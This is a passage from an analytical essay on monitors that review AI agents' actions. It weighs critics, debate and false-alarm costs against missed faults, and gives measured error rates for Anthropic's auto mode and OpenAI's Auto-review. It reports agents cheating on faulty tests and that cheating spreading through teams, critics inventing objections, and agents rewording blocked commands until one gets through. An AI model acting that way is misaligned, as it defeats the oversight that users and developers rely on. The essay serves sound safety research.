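A code reviewer can run a program and see what happens. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checks which are accurate, hard to game and take few resources to run exist only where something formal determines the answer, such as a proof, the execution of a program or the rules of a game. Many of an agent's actions have no such formal test. For example, a critic can't send an email to test whether it will offend a customer, because the email can't be taken back.

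Harm that comes later is especially hard to demonstrate. Suppose an agent deletes old records to free up space, and a tax inspector asks for them the next year. When the agent proposes the deletion, the critic has no conflicting record or failed test to point to. It can predict trouble, but the judge may find evaluating that prediction as hard as deciding about the deletion without help. Saunders and colleagues give a larger example, in which assessing a plan to solve climate change may raise difficult economic questions that depend on predictions about the climate.

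A fault may also have no single location. McAleese and colleagues did not test their critic on bugs spread across many lines of a program, and they note that such bugs may be hard to locate or explain. The same problem arises when an agent takes twenty steps that are each reasonable but together leave a system without a working backup.

When the fault depends on what the user wanted, more computation may not help. OpenAI can give the checks it uses in training extra information about the task, so they don't rely on guesses about the developer's intentions. Its deployed reviewer has to work with incomplete instructions, and Trębacz and colleagues report that many apparent faults turn out to be false alarms or misreadings of what the user meant. When developers rejected comments because they had designed the code that way, the reviewer had no means of finding out that the design was intentional.

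In the branch case, a critic could show that `search-v2` contains a colleague's work that exists nowhere else. This is good evidence of harm, and the judge can check it. But the critic can't prove that the user wanted to keep the branch, and a judge that demanded such proof would allow the deletion.

A sceptic's default therefore works better than an opponent's for judging permission. The judge can require the agent to point to the message that authorises the deletion, then read that message for itself. Auto mode's soft rules, which an explicit request can override, already work roughly like this. If the agent can't point to such a message, it has to ask the user.

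## Whether an assigned opponent leads to better decisions

An opponent could still improve decisions by finding faults that nobody else would look for. The argument for appointing one has three premises:

1. A judge who hears only the agent approves too many faulty actions.
2. Someone rewarded for finding faults searches harder than a neutral party.
3. The judge can check the opponent's claims.

If all three are true, the opponent supplies real objections that the judge would have missed, and the judge can discard the false ones. If the judge is already strict, or a neutral critic would search just as hard, an opponent adds little. If the judge can't check the claims, an opponent may persuade the judge to block sound actions.

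In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a version of this idea for AI, in which two systems argue in front of a judge less capable than either. In their experiments, a judge with a limited view of an image classified it better when debaters revealed parts of it. In 2024 tests with language models, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the judge couldn't read the passage under discussion, but Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none when the judge had all the material. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

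Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues to the judge and nobody answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that some studies told the adviser which answer to defend, even when it was wrong. This can make consultancy look worse than it would be in practice.

### A judge who hears only one side

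Elasky and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid both problems. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a task and argued for it. A critic running on the same model read the solution, decided whether it agreed, and argued for the position it had chosen. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The judge could read the whole task, and neither debater had to defend a view it hadn't chosen. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

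The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a grid. A computer can check the answers to both, so the researchers knew which verdicts were wrong. They scored judges by macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. The table gives the change in this score from consultancy to debate, in points out of 100. The gpt-oss models are OpenAI models that anyone can download.

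| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance, though the test was too small to rule out a real effect of three to five points. In the three pairings that improved, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. For a monitor, an accepted wrong solution is a missed fault, though Elasky and colleagues call it a "false positive". The missed-fault rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the false-alarm rate stayed roughly the same.

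These judges approved too often without a critic, but the proposer's persuasion doesn't seem to have been the main reason. The researchers also gave judges the solution alone, or the solution with only the critic's opening statement. The next table shows two judges' scores on code, with Qwen3.5-122B as proposer and critic throughout.

| What the judge received | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
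|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 66.1 | 80.1 |
| Solution and the proposer's defence | 69.2 | 80.5 |
| Solution and the critic's opening | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Full debate | 83.3 | 83.7 |

The smaller judge did no better when it was given the solution without a defence, so its main weakness was that it couldn't find the errors by itself. Claude Code's auto mode withholds the agent's explanations from its monitor, which guards against persuasion but wouldn't have helped here. A stronger judge raised the consultancy score from 69.2 to 80.5 and cut debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 3.3. A developer with a weak judge might therefore gain nearly as much from a better judge as from a critic.

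Making the judge more suspicious was a poor substitute for either. The original instructions told it, among other things, to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example itself. When the researchers removed these instructions, the smaller judge's consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 77.4, which halved debate's advantage to 7.3 points. The suspicious judge had rejected too many correct solutions. In a sample of debates where it wrongly rejected a solution that both debaters supported, it had often invented a counterexample, sometimes through an arithmetic mistake.

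One judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was too strict and rejected many correct solutions when it had no other input. The critic's opening statement raised the share of correct solutions the judge accepted by 33.3 percentage points, and the share of incorrect ones by 8.5. This critic helped mostly by agreeing with the proposer. An opponent assigned to object every time couldn't have done that, and might have made an overly strict judge worse.

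### Why two partisans can cost less than one investigator

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gave an influential economic argument that partisans search harder than a neutral investigator. As Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) summarise it in *Sequential Advocacy*, the argument starts from the idea that an employer can verify a decision more easily than the information behind it, so the investigator's pay has to depend on the decision.

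Suppose a town can widen a road, narrow it or leave it alone. Long queues would be evidence for widening, and accidents would be evidence for narrowing. Searching for either kind of evidence takes an investigator one unit of effort and has a 25% chance of success. The town changes the road only if all the evidence found supports the same change. If both searches succeed, or neither does, the road stays as it is.

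The town hires one investigator and pays 8 units if the road changes.

| Searches | Chance of a change | Average pay | Effort | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 25% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 37.5% | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The second search doubles the effort but raises the chance of a change by only half, because its findings may cancel out those of the first. With pay of 8 units, the investigator gains as much from both searches as from one. With any less, they would skip the second. A full investigation therefore costs the town 3 units on average for effort worth only 2.

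Now suppose the town hires two advocates and pays each one only if the road changes in the direction they argue for. An advocate wins if their search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 25% × 75% = 18.75% of the time. A prize of 5⅓ units then gives each advocate an average of 1 unit, which just covers the effort. The town pays an average of 2 units for both searches instead of 3.

With q for the chance that a search succeeds and c for its cost, the average pay needed is:

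one investigator: 2c(1 − q) / (1 − 2q)

two advocates: 2c

The first amount grows without limit as q approaches one half. Once q reaches one half, a second search no longer raises the chance of a change, so no pay based on the decision will persuade one person to make both searches.

The argument depends on what the town can pay for, because the single investigator would have no reason to skip a search if the town could pay directly for each piece of evidence. But a later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, lets pay depend on the information as well as the decision and still finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

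Beniers and colleagues add that the employer can pay less if the advocates search in turn. When both search at the same time over a long period and one finds evidence early, the other can no longer win outright and has no reason to continue, unless the employer also pays for a draw. If the second advocate starts after the first has finished, the employer can reward the second for keeping the road as it is if the first found evidence, and for changing it if the first found none. The second advocate then earns the prize by finding evidence in either case. Searching in turn causes delay. Action monitors already work in this order, since the critic starts once the agent has proposed something.

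### What partisans leave out

A reward for winning gives a partisan a reason to hide evidence as well as look for it. Suppose a critic investigates the deletion of `search-v2` and discovers that the main branch already contains all the work in `search-v2`. That makes the deletion much less harmful, but a critic rewarded only for getting actions blocked has no reason to mention it.

Krishna and Morgan (1999) found in *A Model of Expertise* that a single biased expert withholds substantial information from a decision maker, and that adding a second expert biased in the same direction never helps. Elasky and colleagues got a similar result when they gave the judge two proposers, each defending its own solution. Scores didn't improve significantly in one pairing and fell by 5.6 points in another, so debate's advantage didn't come simply from using more computation or giving the judge more to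 read.

Stephenson, in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* (2011), lists further drawbacks of advocates, who may distort evidence, fabricate it or duplicate each other's work. He also describes a case in which they don't search at all. Suppose a legislature will adopt a new policy only if two pieces of evidence support it. A neutral investigator might look for both. But if two rival advocates can each look for only one, neither can succeed without the other's help, so neither has a reason to begin. Some faults in an agent's work also depend on two facts. For example, deleting a file may be harmful only because it has no backup and a colleague still needs it. One critic with access to both facts would be a better choice than two rivals who can each check only one.

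An adviser can also be somewhere between neutral and partisan. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2007) studied advisers who want the same outcome as the decision maker but start with different beliefs. An adviser who disagrees more has a stronger incentive to gather information but reveals less of it. Even so, the decision maker does best with an adviser who disagrees at least somewhat. Such an adviser is more like a sceptic than an opponent, because evidence could change the adviser's mind.

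### Cross-examination without a right of reply

An opponent can also attack the other side's evidence without producing any of its own. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models this in a court where a plaintiff and a defendant search for evidence and choose what to disclose, but can't forge any. Cross-examination tests whether the plaintiff has hidden something, and some honest plaintiffs fail the test.

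The defendant's lawyer cross-examines the plaintiff to win the case, not to find the truth. Broader questions make more plaintiffs look dishonest, but the court knows this and gives less weight to a plaintiff's failure under questioning. The lawyer therefore broadens the questions until such a failure is only just enough to win. If cross-examination did not change how both sides searched for evidence, the court would make as many errors as it would without cross-examination, but more of them would favour the defendant.

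Both sides search less for evidence. The defendant needs less of it because it can win through questioning, and the plaintiff gains less from evidence that questioning may discredit. The court therefore has less information and makes worse decisions.

In an example from *Cross-Examination*, an earlier draft by Fluet and Lanzi (2021), a patient sues for harm after a treatment, and an old medical record may show a condition that explains the harm. Without cross-examination, the defendant searches for the record and finds it 70% of the time if it exists, and the court errs in 20.9% of cases. With cross-examination, the defendant stops searching and asks questions so broad that 92.3% of patients with no record to hide appear to be hiding one, and the court's error rate rises to 33.4%.

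A right of reply repairs much of the damage. In many courts, the plaintiff's own lawyer can ask follow-up questions, known as redirect examination. These would expose an overly broad question, so the other side has to ask narrower ones. Fluet and Lanzi illustrate the effect with invented values in the 2026 model:

| Procedure | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Dishonest plaintiffs who fail | Correct decisions |
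|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and reply | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |

The right of reply lets more dishonest plaintiffs escape, but it protects far more honest ones. Even with a reply, questioning isn't always worthwhile. In a second example, where the available questions made honest people look guilty more easily, the court was right 76.8% of the time without questioning, 71.7% with cross-examination alone, and 76.0% with cross-examination and a reply.

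Fluet and Lanzi also show that if the judge can ask the same questions as an opponent, neutral questioning by the judge yields the same information as the opponent's questioning followed by a reply. An opponent is therefore most useful when the judge lacks the skill or time to investigate. Elasky and colleagues' results fit this, since the critic added much less once the judge was as capable as the debaters.

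For an action monitor, a right of reply would let the agent answer a critic's objection before the judge decides. For example, the agent could point to the message in which the user approved a payment.

### When the investigator is a trained model

The argument in *Advocates* is about people who work for pay and for whom searching for evidence takes effort. A deployed language model earns no wage, so a developer who wants a longer search can give it more computing time and tell it to look for evidence on both sides. The developer pays for the computation but doesn't have to offer the model a bonus for a second search whose findings might cancel out those of the first.

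Incentives matter more during training, when the developer rewards some outputs to make similar ones more likely. If a model earned a reward only when its report changed the judge's decision, it could learn to stop after one finding, like the town's investigator. A developer can avoid this by rewarding correct findings directly, as OpenAI could with CriticGPT because contractors had planted the bugs. When nobody knows the right answer, as with many questions about what a user wanted, the reward may have to depend on the judge's decision, which would make Dewatripont and Tirole's argument relevant again.

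But a critic that earns a reward whenever the judge blocks an action will learn whatever leads to blocks, including false objections. DeepSeek's proof checker could at first earn its reward in a similar way, by inventing errors. Language models can also misquote a file or invent a log entry, whereas the parties in Fluet and Lanzi's model can't forge evidence. A judge that relies on a critic's quotations therefore has less reliable evidence than the court in that model.

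The fall in searching that Fluet and Lanzi predict would probably also have to develop in training. A critic trained against an agent might learn that a broad accusation works as well as an investigation. A model that is only told to play the opponent has no such incentive. The economic argument therefore also gives little reason to expect such a model to search harder than a neutral one with the same computing budget and an instruction to be thorough. Telling it to play the opponent might still direct its attention towards faults, but that would be an effect of the prompt, which a developer can measure.

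### Whether the judge checks the claims

In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the judge gained nothing from the critic's objections. Elasky and colleagues' explanation is that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims.

Neither failing pairing met the first condition. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge working alone, and the Qwen3.5-35B critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them. That isn't enough to make a model a useful critic, because it also has to check solutions better than the judge does alone.

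To test the second condition, the researchers reviewed correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. The three judges that benefited from debate did so in at least 91% of the debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancy cases, 31% of debates and 16% of cases where it received only the critic's opening. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 67%, 53% and 25%. These two judges summarised the critic's objection as if it were a witness's testimony and checked less than they had without a critic.

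This explanation is plausible but not well tested. It rests on five pairings, and the same two failed both conditions, so the experiment can't separate the conditions' effects. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models. Still, a developer can test both conditions before relying on a critic. This involves scoring the critic and the judge separately on cases with known answers, and reading the judge's reasoning to check whether the judge tests the objections.

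The judges that benefited scored within three points of the critic itself. Much of their gain may therefore have come from adopting the verdicts of a better classifier. If so, a developer could get a similar result by letting the critic decide. A separate judge is more useful when the critic has a reason to mislead, but Elasky and colleagues didn't train their critics to win or tell them to oppose every solution.

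Argument after the critic's opening made almost no difference. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they received the full debate or only that opening. This seems to conflict with Fluet and Lanzi's finding that a right of reply is essential. Replies probably added little because the critic was allowed to agree. It usually erred by accepting a bad solution and seldom by inventing an objection to a good one, so the proposer had few false charges to answer. An opponent that must always object would make many more false charges, and a reply could then be more useful.

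Checking is also easier in code and logic puzzles than in much of an agent's work, where no test can settle what a user wanted. Elasky and colleagues present the use of debate outside checkable tasks as a hypothesis they haven't tested. Another difficulty is the obfuscated-arguments problem, where an argument can be persuasive but too complicated for the judge to evaluate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate in 2025 that aims to reduce this problem.

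In one respect, a critic may be better suited to monitoring agents than to this experiment. The judge here had all the relevant material, but an action monitor often doesn't. Auto mode's monitor, for example, generally doesn't receive tool results. A critic that could open the invoice or list a branch's contents might help such a monitor, as debaters helped judges who couldn't read the passage.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

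Psychologists and management researchers have studied the same choice in human groups. A devil's advocate argues against a proposal because somebody assigned them the role, while a sincere dissenter disagrees with it. In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that using a devil's advocate led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation without formal criticism.

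In a 2001 study, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers had groups of four discuss a personal-injury case with either a sincere dissenter or one of three versions of a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking in the rest of the group than any of the devil's advocates did. The two findings are compatible, since an assigned critic may be better than no critic and still worse than a sincere one. But Nemeth and her colleagues did not measure whether people reached the right answer.

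It is unclear what sincerity would mean for a language model, and a model acting as judge may not respond to sincerity as people do. But any judge has a simpler reason to prefer a critic that can agree. If a critic objects to every action, the judge can learn whether a particular action is faulty only from the evidence given with the objection, not from the objection itself.

Suppose 10% of actions are faulty, and a critic that is free to agree objects to 80% of the faulty actions and 10% of the sound ones. The chance that an action is faulty rises from 10% to about 47% if the critic objects, and falls to about 2.4% if it agrees. If an opponent always objects, the chance stays at 10% until the judge examines the evidence.

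Such an opponent can still be useful when the judge can test every claim, as Koren did with Codex's objections to his economic theory. When the answer depends partly on what the user meant, as in the branch case, the critic should search hard for a fault, report any evidence that favours the action, and be free to conclude that it found nothing wrong.

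## The cost of false alarms and of missed faults

Even a monitor that is allowed to report no faults will sometimes report one that doesn't exist. The main objection to fault-finding monitors is that this happens too often, because a model told to look for problems will usually find some, real or not. After checking a few false reports, people start to ignore the rest or switch the monitor off, and then they miss real faults.

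When Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, first tried a simple AI reviewer on its engineers' code, the reviewer made many vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that weren't there and recommended error handling for functions that already had it. The company replaced it with a coordinated group of up to seven specialised reviewers.

False alarms can also lead to missed faults, because people switch off checks that interrupt them too often. A permission prompt for a harmless action is a kind of false alarm, and Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed the prompts altogether at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues describe Codex users who react the same way and switch to a mode without a sandbox.

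### When a finding is worth reporting

Trębacz and colleagues want OpenAI's code reviewer to report a finding only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. Write p for the chance that the finding is correct, S for the cost it would save, V for the cost of having a person verify it, and F for the further damage if it is a false alarm. The value of reporting it is:

pS − V − (1 − p)F

The reviewer should therefore report the finding when:

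p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose fixing a bug would save three hours of work, checking the report takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The reviewer should then report the bug if it is more than 15% likely to be real. If fixing the problem would save only five minutes, the threshold rises to 120%, so the finding isn't worth reporting even if it is certainly correct. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

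The reviewer's designers preferred precision in deployment because developers bypass a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. During training they prefer sensitivity, meaning the checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, because a false alarm wastes less human time when no developer has to read each finding.

Oversensitive checks still cause problems in training, because a model that learns to satisfy them may become overcautious or write in a stilted way that frustrates users. For this reason, Trębacz and colleagues advise against using the same verifier for both purposes.

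An action monitor sends most of its findings to the agent instead of a person. That makes V small, but a false alarm stops a sound action, at least briefly.

### Auto mode's two stages

Anthropic split auto mode's review into two stages to reduce false alarms without having the model reason carefully about every action. In the first stage, the model gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. Actions it allows run, and those it flags go to the second stage, where the model reviews the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

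Anthropic tested an early version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of actions.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Missed faults among 52 real overeager actions | Missed faults among 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can clear a flagged action but can't flag one that the first stage allowed, so it can only lower the false-alarm rate and raise the missed-fault rate. In many of the misses, the model mistook a user's remark for consent, and longer reasoning may give it more chances to justify an action this way.

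The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the monitor in response to Apollo Research's attacks, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. However, the attacks were synthetic and more malicious than ordinary agent errors.

To apply the early rates to everyday work, suppose one action in 1,000 is faulty. Among 10,000 actions, 10 are faulty and 9,990 are sound.

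| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | about 9 | about 8 |
| False alarms | about 849 | about 40 |
| Precision | 1.1% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 809 false alarms and misses about one more fault. Calculated from the unrounded figures, that is roughly 780 false alarms avoided per extra miss. If each false alarm wastes one minute, the second stage saves time overall as long as the average extra miss wastes less than 13 hours of work. This holds for a deleted scratch file but not for a deleted production database. In practice, few users would tolerate 849 false alarms, and the first stage's better catch rate would do little good if they turned it off.

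Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% is noticeable over a long session. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in 100 checked actions is:

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

The first stage alone would almost certainly produce at least one false block, and would produce 8.5 on average. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of recent sessions at the software company Gusto included a block. That figure includes correct blocks as well as false ones, and sessions vary in length, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the calculation.

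### Auto-review's error rates

Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on requests to leave the sandbox that OpenAI employees had already approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. If the employees had always decided correctly, the false-alarm rate would be 0.9%, but some of the refusals may have caught faults that the employees had missed. Across all actions, including those that stayed in the sandbox and needed no review, the approval rate was 99.93%.

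In tests of recall, the share of faults caught, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Recall on injections fell to 90.2% when the test included those that deleted or altered data. Reportedly, most of the additional misses were not serious, and researchers often agreed with the reviewer's decision. Auto-review rejected at least one action in 96.1% of a hard set of complete transcripts.

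These results can't show whether Auto-review misses fewer faults than auto mode. OpenAI's overeager actions were synthetic, while Anthropic's 52 came from real sessions, and the two systems review different actions.

An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs compared complete systems, using 72 prompt-injection scenarios with ten attempts each. None of the attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access and no review. Without auto mode, attacks on the Claude models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of their resistance did not come from the monitor. Auto-review had a larger effect in absolute terms, but it stopped a smaller share of attacks than one might expect from OpenAI's own recall figures. OpenAI released a new version shortly before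 Anthropic published the results.

Both monitors did much worse when users left the limits of a task unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests with a clear goal but an unclear scope or level of risk. Auto mode's classifier missed 70.3% of the faulty actions it reviewed and blocked 31.9% of the sound ones. The overall miss rate was 81.0%, because agents also caused harm by editing project files, and the classifier doesn't review those edits. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to the different workload.

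In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran newer versions of both products on the same requests. Claude Code missed 13 of 24 faulty actions and blocked 19 of 52 sound ones. Codex, which they set to review more commands than by default, missed 78 of 84 and blocked 12 of 116. Neither monitor blocked faulty actions significantly more often than sound ones.

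The monitors often lacked the rule that made an action faulty, which helps explain those poor results. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. Across the two products and a third, Qwen Code, 132 of the 143 faulty actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results.

Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and had the monitors judge the same actions again. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. Codex's miss rate fell from 92% to between 20% and 26% over two runs, and its false-alarm rate fell from 10% to 3%. As with OpenAI's code reviewer, better information reduced both kinds of error. But the limits in this test came from the answer key, and real users may leave some out or get them wrong.

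### What happens after a block

A false alarm does less damage if the agent can recover from it without the user's help. Anthropic says a false alarm in auto mode usually leads to only one retry, because auto mode gives the agent a reason for each refusal. If every false alarm ended the session instead, a third of the 100-action runs in the earlier calculation would fail.

When the reviewer in Codex denies an action, according to OpenAI, the agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative and must not seek the same result through a workaround. If it has no such alternative, it must stop and ask the user. A user who thinks the reviewer was wrong can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then checks the action again with the user's approval on record, but can still refuse it if the policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of denial.

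Retries also give a faulty action more chances to get through. Suppose an agent keeps rewording the same bad command and the monitor has a 17% chance of missing each version. If the chances are independent, at least one of three versions gets through 43% of the time:

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

The true figure is probably lower for simple rewordings, since a monitor that detects a fault once will often detect it again. An agent that learns from each refusal could do better than chance.

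Both products therefore limit repeated denials. Auto mode's limit is three in a row or 20 in a session, at which point it ends the process if no user is available to take over. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews in that turn.

Verma and colleagues measured the effect of letting agents revise their plans after a check on tool calls blocked a call. Agents carried out unsafe calls in 7.7% of runs without revision and 7.1% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.614). The false-alarm rate fell from 2.2% to 1.7% with revision, and agents completed about 71% of tasks either way.

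None of the 31 revised plans replaced one unsafe call with another, but with so few attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. The agents also weren't trying to evade the check. The evidence supports using retries to help agents continue their work, but there is little sign that retries alone improve safety.

### How human approvers compare

A monitor that misses 17% of faults may still be an improvement, depending on what it replaces. Anthropic says auto mode is much safer than running an agent without checks but arguably worse than careful manual approval of every action. But people seldom review so carefully. Users were accepting 93% of permission prompts when Anthropic first described auto mode, and later 97%.

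Approval rates alone can't show how many faults people miss, so Anthropic measured this directly in a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, published in August 2026. The testers worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. The researchers also gave the same commands to auto mode.

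| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Combining the two would have caught only six more commands than auto mode alone. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

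The difference is too large to dismiss, though the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favours a monitor that is better at recognising danger than at judging consent. Anthropic doesn't report false alarms from this study, so the comparison covers only missed faults.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

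This comparison is weaker because users chose their mode. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on production systems. If others do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because they involve riskier work. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice makes sense only if the person reviews just a few important actions, since the testers became less attentive with every batch of prompts.

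### A missed fault that other agents copy

A missed fault can do harm beyond the action itself. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when other agents can see one agent's cheating. Each agent received a programming task with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules prohibited tailoring code to the test and required agents to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

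When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file containing their teammates' code. Software labelled each piece of code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest solutions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The label accounted for part of the effect. Copying fell from 96% to 68% after the addition of a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. This suggests that correcting a missed fault later helps but doesn't fully undo the influence of the original acceptance.

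Correctly rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it if the code stayed in the file. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. They could see a method that worked on the test, even when the code was labeled as rejected. A monitor may therefore need to both reject faulty work and keep it away from other agents, though Vaid has not tested whether removing it would stop the copying.

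Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. This time nothing was labelled. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, it reached only 12%.

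The spread of cheating depended on the model and the task. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, every agent followed the rules on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and a task that no honest agent can pass makes cheating unusually tempting. The experiments show that a missed fault can cause many more when agents share their results, but not how often this happens in ordinary work. In OpenAI's formula, S, the harm avoided by catching the first fault, should include harm from the later faults it would have caused.

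### Letting reversibility set the threshold

Anthropic's two stages apply the same standard to every action they review, although the cost of a mistake varies enormously. Write p for the chance that an action is faulty, F for the cost of blocking it if it is sound, and H for the cost of allowing it if it is faulty. Blocking is cheaper on average when:

p > F / (F + H)

Suppose a false block wastes two minutes. If the agent tries to delete a temporary folder that would take six minutes to rebuild, the monitor should block the deletion only if the chance of a fault exceeds 25%. If the agent tries to delete the only copy of 24 hours of work, the threshold drops to about 0.14%, or 1 in 700, so the monitor should block almost any such deletion that the user hasn't clearly requested.

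Such a strict standard would cause too many false alarms if applied to every action, but it may be acceptable for irreversible ones. In Anthropic's study of its customers' tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, or 80 in 10,000. If auto mode used its first-stage verdict only for those 80, an 8.5% false-alarm rate would produce about seven false blocks. The rate would probably be higher for irreversible actions, since they tend to look dangerous. But even if the monitor wrongly blocked half of them, there would be 40 false alarms, compared with 849 if the strict standard applied to everything.

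The rule works only if the monitor judges reversibility correctly. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests with explicit limits, Codex's reviewer gave 76 faulty actions a low rating for authorisation. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. For 15 of those 16, its explanation described the action as reversible, small or limited in scope. A cancelled job can be restarted, for example, but its owner may lose hours of work. Once a user has stated a limit, there is little reason for the monitor to guess whether breaking it would matter.

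Developers can also make more actions reversible. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built Caper, which saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace and runs each shell command there before deciding whether to allow it. A model reviews a short report of what the command changed, which protected files it read and whether it tried to use the network. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

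Of 682 tasks where a reasonable request could lead to harm, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper and 14.8% with auto mode. In a second set, destructive code was hidden inside tools that the user had asked the agent to run, and 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper and 62.7% with auto mode. When the tools in matching tasks were harmless, Caper blocked 1.0% of the tasks, while the same reviewing model without the report blocked 61.8%. Auto mode's classifier ran on an OpenAI model in these tests, so the product may perform differently.

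The snapshot must be paired with a decision before anything leaves the workspace. Wu and colleagues also tested a system that showed the agent its changes afterwards and left it to undo them. On the tasks with hidden destructive code, the agent undid changes in only 66 of 102 runs, and 35.3% of runs ended in harm. Caper can't undo a sent email, a payment or a password leak, so it keeps the network off while it tests a command. Actions that must reach the outside world still need the strict threshold.

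A block can also lead the agent to make its next attempt safer. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a command for updating a database also dropped three tables. Caper detected that the database had shrunk, restored it and blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update that the user needed. A monitor could also require an agent to save copies of `login-fix` and `search-v2` before asking again to delete them from the server, so that the team could restore the branches in minutes if the deletion turned out to be a mistake.

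## Errors that several monitors share

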